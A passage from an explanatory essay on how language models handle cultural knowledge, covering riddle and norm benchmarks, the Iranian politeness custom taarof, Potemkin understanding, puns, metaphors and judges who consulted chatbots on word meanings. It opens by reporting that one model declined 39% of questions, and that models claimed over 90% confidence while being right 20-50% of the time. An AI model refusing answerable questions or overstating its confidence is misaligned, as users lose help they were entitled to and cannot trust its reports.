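Chen, Huang and colleagues treat that fall as a failure of cultural coverage, but caution may explain part of it. Claude Opus 4.7 declined to answer 39% of all questions, more than twice as many as any other model, and the scoring penalises this. When it answered, it was right 64.5% of the time, second only to Gemini. A foreigner who wants advice about a funeral is better off with a model that declines to answer than with one that invents a custom. Most models seldom decline. The riddle prompt included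 an instruction to admit not having an answer, yet the models did so in less than 1% of the answers that people or simple rules had marked. On the MSQA questions, most of the models whose confidence the researchers measured were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they reported more than 90% confidence.

### Whether more reading would close the gaps

A model may fail to answer a question about a culture because nobody has written the answer down, because the answer is in print too rarely for the model to learn it, or because the model has learned it but doesn't produce it when asked in a particular way. More training text would help with rare facts, and better prompts or further post-training might bring out what a model has learned but doesn't use. None of these would supply a norm that nobody has recorded.

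**Learned but not elicited.** Changing the language of the prompt is one way to look for hidden knowledge. Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of their test for 16 societies in the language of the local questionnaire, and the average correlations rose by between 0.04 and 0.12. The variation ratios also rose, with the largest increase for Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.41 to 0.82. That ratio alone overstates the improvement, because Claude's correlation with the survey rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. Much of the added variation therefore didn't match the survey, and Claude moved from Typical towards Shuffled in the terms of the toy example.

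Translation in the other direction helped a little. Nguyen and colleagues gave five strong models English versions of riddles from five of the communities whose riddles were hardest for models, and accuracy rose from 22% to 32%. The same models solve about 69% of riddles from communities whose languages are common online, so translation closed only about a fifth of the gap. Accuracy rose by 14 to 18 percentage points on riddles from Yoruba, Buginese and Lumasaba, but showed no detectable gain on those from Sudanese Arabic. In a similar experiment on MSQA, the score rose from 21.1 to 25.5.

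Models sometimes have cultural knowledge that a test can miss. *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) tested older models and found that they often knew more about China, India and Japan than about Germany or Spain, even though they did poorly when the questions were in Chinese or Hindi. Chen, Huang and colleagues also asked models the same questions up to 32 times, and the best answer was often right when a single answer was not. This suggests partial knowledge, although 32 guesses will sometimes include a correct one by luck, and a user normally sees only one answer.

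Nguyen and colleagues sorted languages by how many pages they have in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers often use for training. Overall, the models were steadily less accurate for languages with fewer pages.

| Pages in Common Crawl | Riddles solved |
|---|---|
| 10 million or more | 37.0% |
| 100,000 to 10 million | 30.8% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 18.0% |
| Fewer than 10,000 | 12.7% |

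The amount of text in a language doesn't show how much of it concerns a particular community. There is plenty of Arabic text, yet riddles from Sudan were among the hardest. Models solved 46.3% of the riddles from Chinese speakers in Singapore but 28.5% of those in simplified Chinese from China, where far more people write the language. More Arabic text would help models solve Sudanese riddles only if Sudanese people had written some of it.

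The odds that a model would solve a riddle were also about half as high when the answer contained a very rare word as when the answer was common, after allowing for other differences. For example, a Konkani riddle from India asks for something sweet and layered that people make at Christmas. The answer is *bebinca*, a Goan pudding, but GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both answered *kuswar*, the platter of Christmas sweets on which it is served.

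A small comparison in French suggests that training on the right text can make up for some of this. CroissantLLM, which was trained on text with a large share of French, correctly answered 11 of the 84 French questions in MSQA (13.1%), while a general model of the same size answered 3 (3.6%). This is only weak evidence, because both scores are low and the models differ in other ways. Chen, Huang and colleagues likewise infer the link between scores and training text from the pattern of results, without having seen the training text.

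Web search doesn't reliably help, which suggests that rare facts aren't the whole problem. On MSQA, search raised two models' scores by 4 to 5 points and left a third model's score unchanged. On the riddles, it lowered GPT-5.5's accuracy by 11.8 percentage points. One riddle from Kenya asks for the home of the "Lunatic Express", the nickname of a colonial railway. The answer is the Railway Museum in Nairobi, but several models named the railway itself. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that search strengthens such familiar associations. The page about the railway is easy to find, but the solver needs to notice the word "home".

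**The effect of size.** Larger models can retain more rare facts, and this shows in the results. No model with 8 billion parameters or fewer solved more than 10.4% of the riddles, while Gemma 4, with 31 billion, solved 39.6%. That was about twice as many as the better of two Apertus models with 70 billion parameters. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 open-weight models four-option quiz questions. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered between 35% and 64% correctly, and larger ones between 41% and 72%, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

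The quiz results also show that models can miss facts that many people know. All 30 models gave the correct diameter of a golden sphere in Auroville, an experimental town in India. Only four identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a merchant, though millions of teenagers know the answer. Mosolova and Seddah think that encyclopaedias and textbooks cover facts like the sphere's diameter more systematically.

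Model size made even less difference when researchers tested how well models relate facts to one another. MBZUAI's *Why every language model struggles with the same culture questions* (2026) tested eight open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on the same questions about 170 countries. Food varies from country to country, but neighbours share ingredients and ways of cooking, whereas currencies are mostly specific to one country. None of the models captured this difference. The newer ones treated national dishes as if they were as specific to one country as currencies are, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters did better overall than the 70-billion version. The researchers did not test the largest closed models.

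This seems to contradict the norm study, in which models made societies too similar, but both errors could come from how people write about countries. Articles about a national dish name one nation and seldom mention that its neighbors eat much the same thing. Writers rarely identify views on newspapers with a particular country, so a model may apply the same norms to every society.

Models from different developers also make the same mistakes. Arif and colleagues measured how far apart three open models place 75 countries in their internal states. The distances in any two models correlated at 0.70 to 0.86, although the models differ in size and design. The most likely common factor is the text they learned from. A larger model trained on the same descriptions of Indonesia will probably learn a more detailed version of what those descriptions say.

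Models may also lack some cultural knowledge because it was never written down. This cause is the hardest to establish, because nobody can search for text that doesn't exist. MSQA can't establish it, since all its answers come from published sources. It does show that published knowledge can be hard to find in the languages that make up most of the models' training text. MSQA found direct evidence in English for only 43 of its 913 non-English questions.

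The riddles come a little closer. Nearly all the writers who answered the questionnaire drew on their own experience, and about a third used no online sources. Even so, most of what they asked about, such as a pudding or a political party's nickname, is in print somewhere.

Ordinary norms are better candidates. People write guidebooks and essays about customs that have names, such as taarof in Iran. Algerians and Saudis may differ over eating on a bus, but that difference has no name, and people who have lived in both countries may have learned it from other passengers' faces without ever putting it into words. The models' poor results for talking and reading a newspaper could mean that many norms are like this, or that the right prompt has yet to be found. Eriksson and colleagues say that their data can't separate the two explanations.

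People can write such norms down when asked, for example in a survey. The ratings from the 90 societies are now published, so later models may learn from them. A model that did might finally distinguish Algeria from Saudi Arabia on those 150 scenarios. To find out whether it had learned more than the ratings, researchers would have to test it on a new scenario.

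## Whether models can use and interpret the culture they can describe

In the Iranian custom of taarof, people often make polite offers that they expect others to refuse. A taxi driver, for example, may wave away the fare and say, "Be my guest this time." An Iranian passenger would say that she couldn't possibly accept and insist on paying. A foreign passenger may thank him warmly and get out, which is polite by her own standards but leaves the driver unpaid.

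Anyone who has read about taarof can explain afterwards why a taxi driver offered a free ride. In the taxi, nobody mentions the custom, so the passenger has to recognise the offer as a ritual and find the right reply. Tests of norm prediction don't measure this ability, because the researcher names the behaviour and the model only has to rate it.

### The driver who refuses his fare

In *We Politely Insist*, Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) tested models on TaarofBench, a set of 450 role-play scenarios like this one. Each prompt describes the place, the two people and what one of them has just said, and the model replies as the other. The researchers used academic and cultural sources to define the expected behavior for each scenario, and five native speakers reviewed these definitions. GPT-4 judged whether each reply matched the expected behavior. On a sample of 50 replies, its judgments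 agreed with human ones 94% of the time.

In about 30% of the scenarios, taarof would be out of place, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. When a boss gets up to pour coffee and offers a cup, an employee should decline at first. But if an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers it to the chief executive, declining could seem disrespectful.

Sadr and colleagues tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, a small Llama 3 model, and Dorna, a version of that Llama model trained further on Persian text. They also gave 30 scenarios to 33 people: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (who typically learn a language from family while growing up elsewhere), and 11 people who were not Iranian.

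| Who answered | Right when taarof applies | Right when it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

Where taarof applied, the models scored 40 to 48 percentage points below native speakers. They did no better than people with no Iranian background, although they had surely read far more about Iran. An automatic classifier rated 84% of Llama 3's replies polite, but only 42% of them suited the situation. Native speakers also missed nearly one in five, so an Iranian might sometimes give a reply other than the listed one.

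The models scored much higher when the scenarios were in Persian. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6%, above the heritage speakers' score on the English version, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. The models must therefore have learned a good deal about taarof that they weren't using in English. The English prompts said that the scene was in Iran, but removing the country's name made almost no difference to the three larger models. The models seem to associate taarof more with the Persian language than with Iranians, which would be little help to a student in Toronto who asks in English how to answer her uncle's invitation.

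GPT-4o gave some correct replies for bad reasons. In matched scenarios that differed only in the other person's sex, it replied correctly to women 43.6% of the time and to men 30.9%. When a woman offered to pay for dinner, it insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but explained that men customarily cover the meal. Nobody had told it that it was a man, and the custom here is the same for both sexes. Several of the non-Iranian participants reasoned in the same way. Anyone who insists on paying for that reason will probably respond incorrectly when a man offers to pay.

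Further training closed most of the gap. Sadr and colleagues trained the small Llama model with direct preference optimisation, a form of post-training on pairs of better and worse replies. On scenarios held out of training, its score where taarof applies rose from 37.2% to 79.5%, close to that of native speakers. Without any training, putting twelve worked examples in the prompt raised the score to 57.6%. The trained model's score where taarof doesn't apply also rose, though only from 17 to 19 right answers out of 27, so it hadn't simply learned to refuse.

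On an ability-based account, that is progress in understanding taarof. But the new scenarios came from the same list of customs as the training ones, and each ended after one reply. A real exchange lasts several turns, and the passenger also has to notice when the driver is no longer just being polite and really wants to give her the ride.

### Knowing a convention and acting on it

In October 2026, Van Duijn and colleagues still used the taarof figures as their main example of this problem, although the models tested were two years old. Newer experiments with other conventions have found similar gaps, mostly in small or inexpensive models.

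Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, asked seven small open models 315 questions about Iran, mainly its customs and superstitions. The models got 76.7% of the factual questions right but only 55.4% of those about situations. In one situation, a mother won't let her feverish son eat melon, and the right answer is that traditional Persian medicine classes melon as a "cold" food. The 21-point gap is hard to interpret because the factual questions also covered history and geography and may have been easier.

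Their paired scenarios are more informative. In each pair, one person follows a custom and another breaks it in a way that would seem normal elsewhere. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 accepted 92% of the correct behaviour but rejected only 31% of the violations. Some models approved both of standing up when elders arrive and of staying seated for comfort, so a test with only correct examples would have made them look well informed.

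More training on Persian text didn't fix this. Llama 3.1 accepted 63% of the correct behaviour and rejected 73% of the violations, while Dorna2, its Persian-trained version, accepted 91% and rejected 30%. Dorna2 was much more likely to accept behaviour whether or not it was correct, and its average accuracy across the two kinds of scenario was slightly lower.

*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tests models on units of measurement because, unlike most customs, these have one right answer in each country. If a user mentions buying a thermometer from the French shop Fnac and then asks what temperature a picture shows, a helpful reply would use Celsius. After one such hint, models asked where the user came from named the right country about 80% of the time, and after two hints they were almost always right. They chose the right unit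 much less often. When instructed to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, chose the right unit nearly as often as they named the right country.

Models have the same problem when they translate. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that picked the correct meaning of a culture-specific expression in a quiz and then mistranslated it. Models translated better when they were first asked to list and explain such expressions. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B often recognised a taboo and then failed to respect it. In *CCBENCH* (2026), which used health questions, models were good at leaving out a custom when the user seemed not to follow it, but they rarely picked up on hints that the user did follow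 it.

In several of these experiments the model had the relevant knowledge, and a reminder was enough to bring it out. This failing is milder than ignorance, and developers may be able to train it away. Miao and colleagues found that letting models reason before answering helped, even without advice on what to consider. But people who know a custom well don't usually need a reminder. A dinner guest who has to think about which country she is in each time she is offered something can get through the meal, but she will probably make mistakes when the conversation speeds up.

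### Potemkin understanding

An exam can test people's understanding because they misunderstand concepts in predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will make the middle line one syllable too long, and one well-chosen question will expose the error. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) base their argument on this predictability. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if she has the right rule. If a model answers the keystone correctly but its rule is still wrong, they call this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly all façade.

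GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. When researchers asked it to fill in a missing word in an ABAB poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme. When they asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly said no. A person might give any one of these answers, but it is hard to imagine the same person giving all three.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models could use concepts they could define. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the Shakespearean sonnet and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94.2% of the definitions were right. When a model defined a concept correctly, they asked it to decide whether something was an example, produce an example that met certain conditions, and edit a passage so that it became an example or stopped being one.

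The published failure rates are 0.55 for deciding, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing, but the first is on a different scale. A model that guesses will get half of the yes-or-no questions right, so the rate for deciding is double the actual error rate, which makes 1 equal to guessing. The models were therefore wrong about 28% of the time when deciding, and 40% of the time when producing and editing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at producing examples, getting 23% wrong.

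The blog post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that people fail in this way too. Students memorise definitions for an exam and can't apply them, so a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding in people either. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks. The blogger still suspects that people would do better than the models, and it seems likely that few students who could define a rhyme scheme would fail to find a rhyme.

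Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated the objection that asking for one definition is too weak a test. In a further analysis, they counted a model as passing only if it also classified several examples correctly. This only modestly changed how often it got ten more questions right.

People often have the opposite problem, since they follow customs that they can't explain. If a grandmother and a model both got half marks on a test of wedding customs, she might have earned hers by showing what to do, while the model explained why it is done. An exam that tested only explanations would wrongly rank the model above her.

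The researchers also tested consistency by having each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later asking it to judge what it had written. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its earlier answers about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason before answering. However, DeepSeek-R1 still failed on 52% of the editing tasks, so greater consistency didn't make it better at using the concepts. All these models have since been replaced, so we can infer little about current ones from these rates. The method still works on new models, since anyone can ask one to define a sonnet and then to write one.

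### Choosing an answer and explaining it

Many tests of cultural knowledge are multiple choice, which makes them easy to mark. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) examines what this format fails to measure. The Igbo are a people of southern Nigeria, and about 30 million people speak their language. The researchers wrote 296 questions from community sources, in English and in Igbo. Each question had one version with four possible answers and another that required an explanation in two to four sentences. One question is about the lesson of a proverb that a child hangs his bag at the height his hand can reach. Another is about how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five pieces.

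A native-speaking linguist marked the explanations for 59 of the questions. On these questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 26.0% of the time. None of the other six models explained more than 4.5% correctly.

Uzor and colleagues conclude that models can answer multiple-choice questions by matching patterns, without understanding. One of their questions, about an Igbo proverb, shows how that could happen. The proverb teaches that people share resources first among the extended family and then within the household. One of the wrong options says that resources must be "strictly divided into equal individual portions" to promote "absolute egalitarianism". A reader who had never heard of the Igbo could probably rule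 that out, because few proverbs anywhere sound like it.

Some of the gap would appear in people too. Recognising an answer is easier than producing it, and a guesser gets a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right but almost none of the explanations. Without scores from Igbo speakers on both versions, it's hard to say how much of the gap is specific to models. The marks also depend on one person, who scored each explanation separately for accuracy and richness. The two scores were the same for all 1,415 answers. Uzor and colleagues reasonably argue that a false account can't be rich, but a true account can be plain, and one would expect at least a few of those.

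Strict marking alone probably doesn't explain the result. The linguist could award 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy, and four of the better models averaged between 0.06 and 0.10, so even partial credit was rare. The Igbo language wasn't the main obstacle either, since the linguist classed 93% of the answers to English prompts primarily as fabrications. Gemini's explanations were more accurate in Igbo, averaging 0.78 against 0.24 in English. As with taarof, asking in the culture's own language brought out knowledge that asking in English didn't.

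The researchers also had Gemini mark the other models' explanations. Its ratings of language quality agreed closely with the linguist's, but it rated accuracy far too highly. This matters because many tests now use a model as the judge. GPT-4's task in the taarof study was easier because it was given the expected conduct.

### What the benchmarks leave out

In *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) examined 20 well-known benchmarks from an anthropological perspective. They found that the benchmarks treat culture in four ways: as facts to know, as preferences to share, as something people perform in a particular situation, and as a source of stereotypes to avoid. Most of the prominent benchmarks focus on facts and preferences. The researchers picked the 20 by hand, so their review can't show how common each approach is across the field.

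They list six recurring faults:

- The material comes from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, whose users are disproportionately Western, urban and male.
- Countries stand in for cultures.
- One annotator speaks for a whole people.
- Moral reasoning becomes a number on a survey scale.
- The designers assume agreement where people disagree.
- The scenarios lack the context that would give an act its meaning.

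The taarof and Igbo tests avoid several of these problems. Both drew on native speakers, and the taarof scenarios specify at least the place and the relationship. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticizes TaarofBench as too narrow to assess how well a model fits a culture, since it covers only politeness. That is true, but a broad quiz would not have shown that a model can be polite and still get the culture wrong.

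Neither test deals with disagreement. When the Igbo speakers couldn't agree on a question, Uzor and colleagues changed it or dropped it, as they would have done with one about the estranged brother's envelope. AlKhamissi and colleagues want designers to record such disputes as part of the data. A model could then get credit for predicting that people would argue about the envelope and which points they would dispute.

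### A dragon and a wyvern

Jokes are a useful test of interpretation because the listener has to work out something the speaker leaves unsaid, but they are also easy to memorise. To distinguish interpretation from memorisation, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, ruined each of 200 puns in four ways.

| What replaced the pun word | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original) | Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon. |
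| A word with a similar meaning | Long fairy tales have a tendency to wyvern. |
| A synonym of the hidden phrase | Long fairy tales have a tendency to prolong. |
| Nonsense with a similar sound | Long fairy tales have a tendency to brag gone. |
| A random word | Long fairy tales have a tendency to tick. |

The original pun works because "dragon" sounds like "drag on" and dragons belong in fairy tales. A wyvern is also a kind of dragon, but "wyvern" doesn't sound like "drag on", so substituting it removes the pun. A reader who understood the original will see this at once, but a model that only recognises a familiar sentence, or the general shape of a pun, will tend to call the new version a pun as well.

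Most of the seven models did this. GPT-4o, the best of them, correctly identified the lack of a pun in 59% of the sentences with a synonym of the hidden phrase, but in only 33% of those with similar-sounding nonsense, which is worse than random guessing. The models correctly rejected at least 80% of a set of random sentences, so they weren't simply labeling everything a pun.

A second collection had 1,200 sentences, half of them puns, built on formulas that often introduce puns in English. "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, but it stops being one if "a joke" is replaced with "chaotic." The published scores imply that DeepSeek-R1 labeled roughly four in ten of the non-puns as puns, and GPT-4o about two in ten.

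Zangari and Marcuzzo consider a more charitable explanation, that models may silently repair the sentence, as a person who reads "wyvern" might think of "dragon" and smile at the failed joke. But the models also had to name the two words that made the pun, and their choices often made no sense. Five native English speakers examined 80 of GPT-4o's wrong answers. In 66, the context didn't support one of the meanings GPT-4o had proposed, and in 50, the two words didn't sound or look similar enough.

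Models may have particular difficulty with sound, because tokens can obscure how a word is spelled and don't directly represent how it is pronounced. A person who has been deaf from birth might also miss some puns without lacking a sense of humour. Difficulty with sound would help explain why the models so often got "brag gone" wrong, but not why GPT-4o accepted so many sentences like the one with "prolong", which has neither the sound of the original nor a second meaning.

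The results have other limits. All the puns were in English, people don't always agree on what counts as one, and Zangari and Marcuzzo admit that some of the ruined sentences may be puns by accident. They also didn't test whether showing the models a few ruined puns first would have helped, though examples made a large difference with taarof.

The evidence from joke writing is more favourable. *Jokes Aside* (2026) treats a model's ability to adapt a joke to a new subject and then explain it as a strong sign that the model has learned some of the mechanisms of humour. In one case, the model explained its own pun on "syntax" by saying what the word means in computing and why a computer would need it before it could laugh. But *A Survey of Pun Generation* (2025) notes that models tend to reuse the same pun words. Perhaps they know how a pun works well enough to build one from familiar parts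 but not well enough to notice when one is missing, which is the same pattern as in Potemkin understanding.

Models can rely less on memory to interpret cartoons, because the words alone don't contain the joke. Researchers have built tests from *The New Yorker*'s caption contest, in which readers compete to write the funniest line for a drawing. Models must match a caption to its cartoon, rank captions by how funny they are, and explain the joke, according to *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist* (2026). The ranking results need the most careful interpretation because they measure agreement with the magazine's editors and readers, and someone from Lagos could understand every caption but rank them differently.

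### The clay pot

English speakers talk about spending, saving and wasting time, as if it were money. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argue that people also reason with such metaphors. If they are right, a model that has learned from the writing of several cultures should be able to think about time or death in several ways.

Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, asked whether models do this or only add local details to one culture's way of thinking. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to complete sentences such as "Death is like ..." while avoiding clichés, for the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil, and also with no country named. Twenty attempts at each of five concepts in these six settings produced 600 metaphors. The researchers then used a second model to turn each metaphor into a vector and measured how far apart the vectors were.

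Of the model's 20 metaphors for death in India, 17 described a clay pot breaking and the air inside rejoining the sky, an image from Advaita Vedanta, a school of Hindu philosophy. Most of its Chinese metaphors for death described a fallen leaf returning to its roots, an old idiom. Its metaphors for success in India were more varied and drew on stepwells, hand-woven cloth and the long training of a musician.

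Chang and colleagues suggest that the model often behaves as a translator with a mainly Western outlook. As part of their evidence, they compared the metaphors it wrote when they named no country with those it wrote for each of the five countries. In six of the 20 comparisons between the United States and another country, the metaphors without a country were significantly closer to the American ones, including three of the four comparisons about death. They were closer to the other country's in two, and there was no clear difference in 12. So the American default that other researchers have found in norms appears here for death and time, but not for family or success.

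The clay pot metaphor doesn't fit the idea of the model as a translator, because nobody could produce it by adapting an American metaphor to an Indian setting. It expresses a view of death quite unlike most Western ones. On that view, the air in the pot was never really separate from the air outside, so nothing is lost when the pot breaks. But the model gave the same answer 17 times, even though a billion people don't all think about death in the same way.

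That comparison may also be unfair. Each attempt started afresh, so the model had no record of having already used the pot metaphor. Twenty Indians would probably offer many different metaphors, but one Indian who forgot each answer before giving the next might well repeat herself. Chang and colleagues tested a single model, only in English, and without human answers to compare. Even if the comparison is unfair, the result for users is much the same. If 20 people each ask for a few words to say at an Indian funeral, most of them may get the pot metaphor.

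The experiment also doesn't test whether a model can reason with the metaphor or apply it. Someone who thinks with the image of the pot can infer from it, for example, why a mourner might try not to cling to the body. She may also see that it would comfort one widow but sound cold to another who just wants her husband back. Researchers could test this by asking a model to use a metaphor in a particular conversation and having people who grew up with that metaphor judge the result.

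### Whether interpretation is human work

In *On Models and Marbles*, a 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, Lauren Klein argues that developers have concentrated on reasoning and neglected interpretation, which for her is asking what a poem, a letter or a dance really means. She thinks reasoning depends on interpretation, which she calls "creative, judgment-driven, and irreducibly human".

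One of her examples is the *Blue Marble*, a photograph of the whole Earth that astronauts took in 1972. People have seen it as a fragile home, a world without borders and an advertisement for American technology. The original had the South Pole at the top, but most printed versions put it at the bottom. Whether that matters is a question of interpretation that further measurement of the photograph can't answer. This supports Klein's claim about reasoning, since somebody has to decide what is worth reasoning about.

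It gives less support to the word "irreducibly". If Klein means that only people can produce a good interpretation, that is a prediction that experiments could count against. Models already produce interpretations that people rate highly, such as the GPT-4.5 answers that philosophers preferred. A fair test would need something that critics have not yet written about, because a model can repeat what it has read about the *Blue Marble*. Mancoridis and colleagues partly did this by collecting poems from competitions held after the models' training had ended, but they asked only whether the poems were examples of a technique. Answers about what a new poem means would be harder to mark, because two good critics may disagree and a model that sided with either could have understood the poem.

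Klein's phrase is easier to defend as a claim about who is responsible for interpretation. A critic who says what a poem means is responsible for that judgement and has to defend it to readers who disagree. More depends on the interpretation when people are interpreting events in their own lives. If the widow decides that her brother's envelope is an apology, she may ring him, and the call may turn it into one. A chatbot could suggest that interpretation, which she might never have thought of herself, but it can't reconcile with her brother for her.

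## Models as evidence of what people mean and think

People rightly use a dictionary to find out what English words mean, even though it doesn't understand English. A language model might be useful in the same way, whether or not it understands what it has read, because it has learned from the writing of millions of people. Some judges have asked chatbots what a word in a contract means to ordinary people, and some researchers ask chatbots how the public would answer a survey. Both questions are about people, so a survey of people can test the chatbots' answers.

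### A trampoline in the yard

American judges often follow the ordinary-meaning rule, which gives the words of a contract or statute their everyday sense unless something shows that the writer intended a technical one. The rule exists because ordinary people have to live by these texts and will read them that way. To find that sense, judges usually rely on dictionaries and their own feel for the language. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts's suggestion that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers of English.

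The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced a question of this kind in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024). James Snell had dug a pit, built a retaining wall around it and fitted a trampoline level with the ground, with a decorative wooden surround. A child later got hurt, and Snell's insurer refused to cover the claim. His policy covered "landscaping" but didn't define the word.

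Judge Kevin Newsom found that dictionaries disagreed about what "landscaping" means. One limited it to changes in plant cover, which would exclude paths and lights. Another required that the work be meant to improve how the land looks, but Newsom had once regraded his own yard for a practical purpose and considered that landscaping. Photographs of the trampoline didn't look like landscaping to him, though he couldn't say why. Half as a joke, he had a clerk ask ChatGPT what the word meant.

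According to ChatGPT, landscaping is altering the visible features of an area of land "for aesthetic or practical purposes", and an in-ground trampoline could count. Google's Bard's reply was that it depended on how broadly one defined the word, and that there was no right or wrong answer. Neither reply affected the result, because the court decided against Snell on the ground that he had denied, in his insurance application, that he did playground work. Alabama law treats the application as part of the policy. Newsom agreed, and described his experiment in a separate opinion.

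His main reason for taking chatbots seriously is that they learn from ordinary language, from novels and doctoral theses to gossip magazines and comment threads. They also take a word's context into account. They are cheap, and anyone can use them, including the people whose usage is in question. He considers them fairly transparent too, because judges can publish their exact questions to a chatbot and its replies, whereas they seldom explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. He also prefers models to the other ways of measuring usage. Courts can't afford to run surveys routinely, and critics say that corpus linguists, who count how words occur in large collections of text, have too much freedom in choosing the texts.

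*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that models learn meanings from public use and so take part in the law, which it describes with Wittgenstein's phrase "form of life." A model has read more judgments than any lawyer, but nobody has ever sued one. Newsom's argument doesn't need so strong a claim, because it requires only that people's use of words leaves a record and that the model reflects that record accurately.

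A model trained on a great deal of text may still not show how people use a word, because some of that text is about words. Purushothama and colleagues suspect that a model asked for a meaning draws mostly on what people say about language, in places like dictionaries and forums, rather than on how they use it. Newsom's opinion contains a hint of this. Snell's lawyers had quoted Wikipedia, which defines landscaping as an activity that modifies "the visible features of an area of land". The same eight words appear in the definitions that ChatGPT and Bard gave, so all three definitions may have come from Wikipedia.

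He discusses four drawbacks. Models invent facts, though he thinks this matters less for a general question about meaning. They miss speech that never reaches the internet, which may leave out poorer and rural communities. Lawyers could rephrase a question until they get the answer they want, or someone could try to corrupt the training text. Some people also fear that using models will lead to "robo judges". He thinks none of these drawbacks rules out using models, since he would use them only alongside dictionaries and other tools.

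One of Newsom's footnotes illustrates the problem of missing communities. A toboggan can be a sled or, mainly in the South and the southern Midwest, a knitted cap. ChatGPT gave only the first meaning, omitting one from Newsom's own part of the country, since his court hears appeals from Alabama, Florida and Georgia. He also notes that courts want the meaning a word had when the text was adopted. This would be a difficulty with a law from 1868, though it wasn't with Snell's 2017 policy.

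### Thirty answers and a dog

Later that year, Newsom tried again in the Eleventh Circuit case *United States v. Deleon* (2024). Joseph Deleon had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute, without touching the cashier. Sentencing guidelines increase the penalty if a robber "physically restrained" someone, and earlier decisions required the court to hold that Deleon had.

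Newsom thought those decisions were wrong. He knew of no dictionary that defined the whole phrase, and the meaning of a phrase doesn't always follow from its parts, as "white noise" shows. He asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. The wording of the answers varied, but he found that they shared a core meaning of restraint through bodily contact or some object or device.

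He worried at first that the same question can produce different replies, because chatbots pick partly at random among likely tokens. He came to see this as a strength, since people stopped in the street would also vary their wording around a common core. But developers can adjust a setting so that one model's replies hardly vary, and doing so doesn't change how anybody speaks. The core is also less firm on the disputed point than he suggests, since four of Claude's ten replies counted blocking someone's path, which a robber can do without touching anyone.

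Judges have also used ChatGPT to find out what is common knowledge, which is harder. In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the D.C. Court of Appeals overturned Niya Ross's conviction for animal cruelty. She had left her dog Cinnamon in a parked car for an hour and twenty minutes, with the windows open a few inches, when it was 98°F (37°C) outside. Prosecutors had not shown how hot the car was or that Cinnamon had signs of heat-related distress, and the majority held that common knowledge could not replace that evidence.

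Judge Joshua Deahl dissented. He asked ChatGPT whether leaving a dog in those conditions was harmful, and the answer was "very harmful". He then described an older case in which a German shepherd spent five hours outside at 25°F (−4°C), and the answer was that it depended on the dog. Both answers matched his own view. His colleagues responded with another precedent, in which the court had ruled that jurors could not be sure that a ten-year-old Dodge was worth more than $1,000. ChatGPT's estimate was $3,000 to $5,000, which helped their argument. Deahl then added the words "beyond a reasonable doubt" to the question and got an answer that helped him, which was that it depended on things such as condition and mileage.

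Neither side thought ChatGPT was a good guide to common knowledge. Deahl pointed out that it can also name the forty-first element, niobium. A written fact doesn't show how many people know it, and some common knowledge is seldom written down. Judge Howard, who agreed with the majority, approved of both experiments because neither judge had let ChatGPT make the decision. He worried about confidentiality, since a judge who pastes a draft into a chatbot may be giving it to a company that trains its models on what users type.

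No chatbot determined the outcome of any of the three cases. Lawyers were still discussing Newsom's opinion in 2026. *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts*, an article for Colorado lawyers, starts from his opinion and calls models useful but subject to error and bias.

### Testing models against ordinary readers

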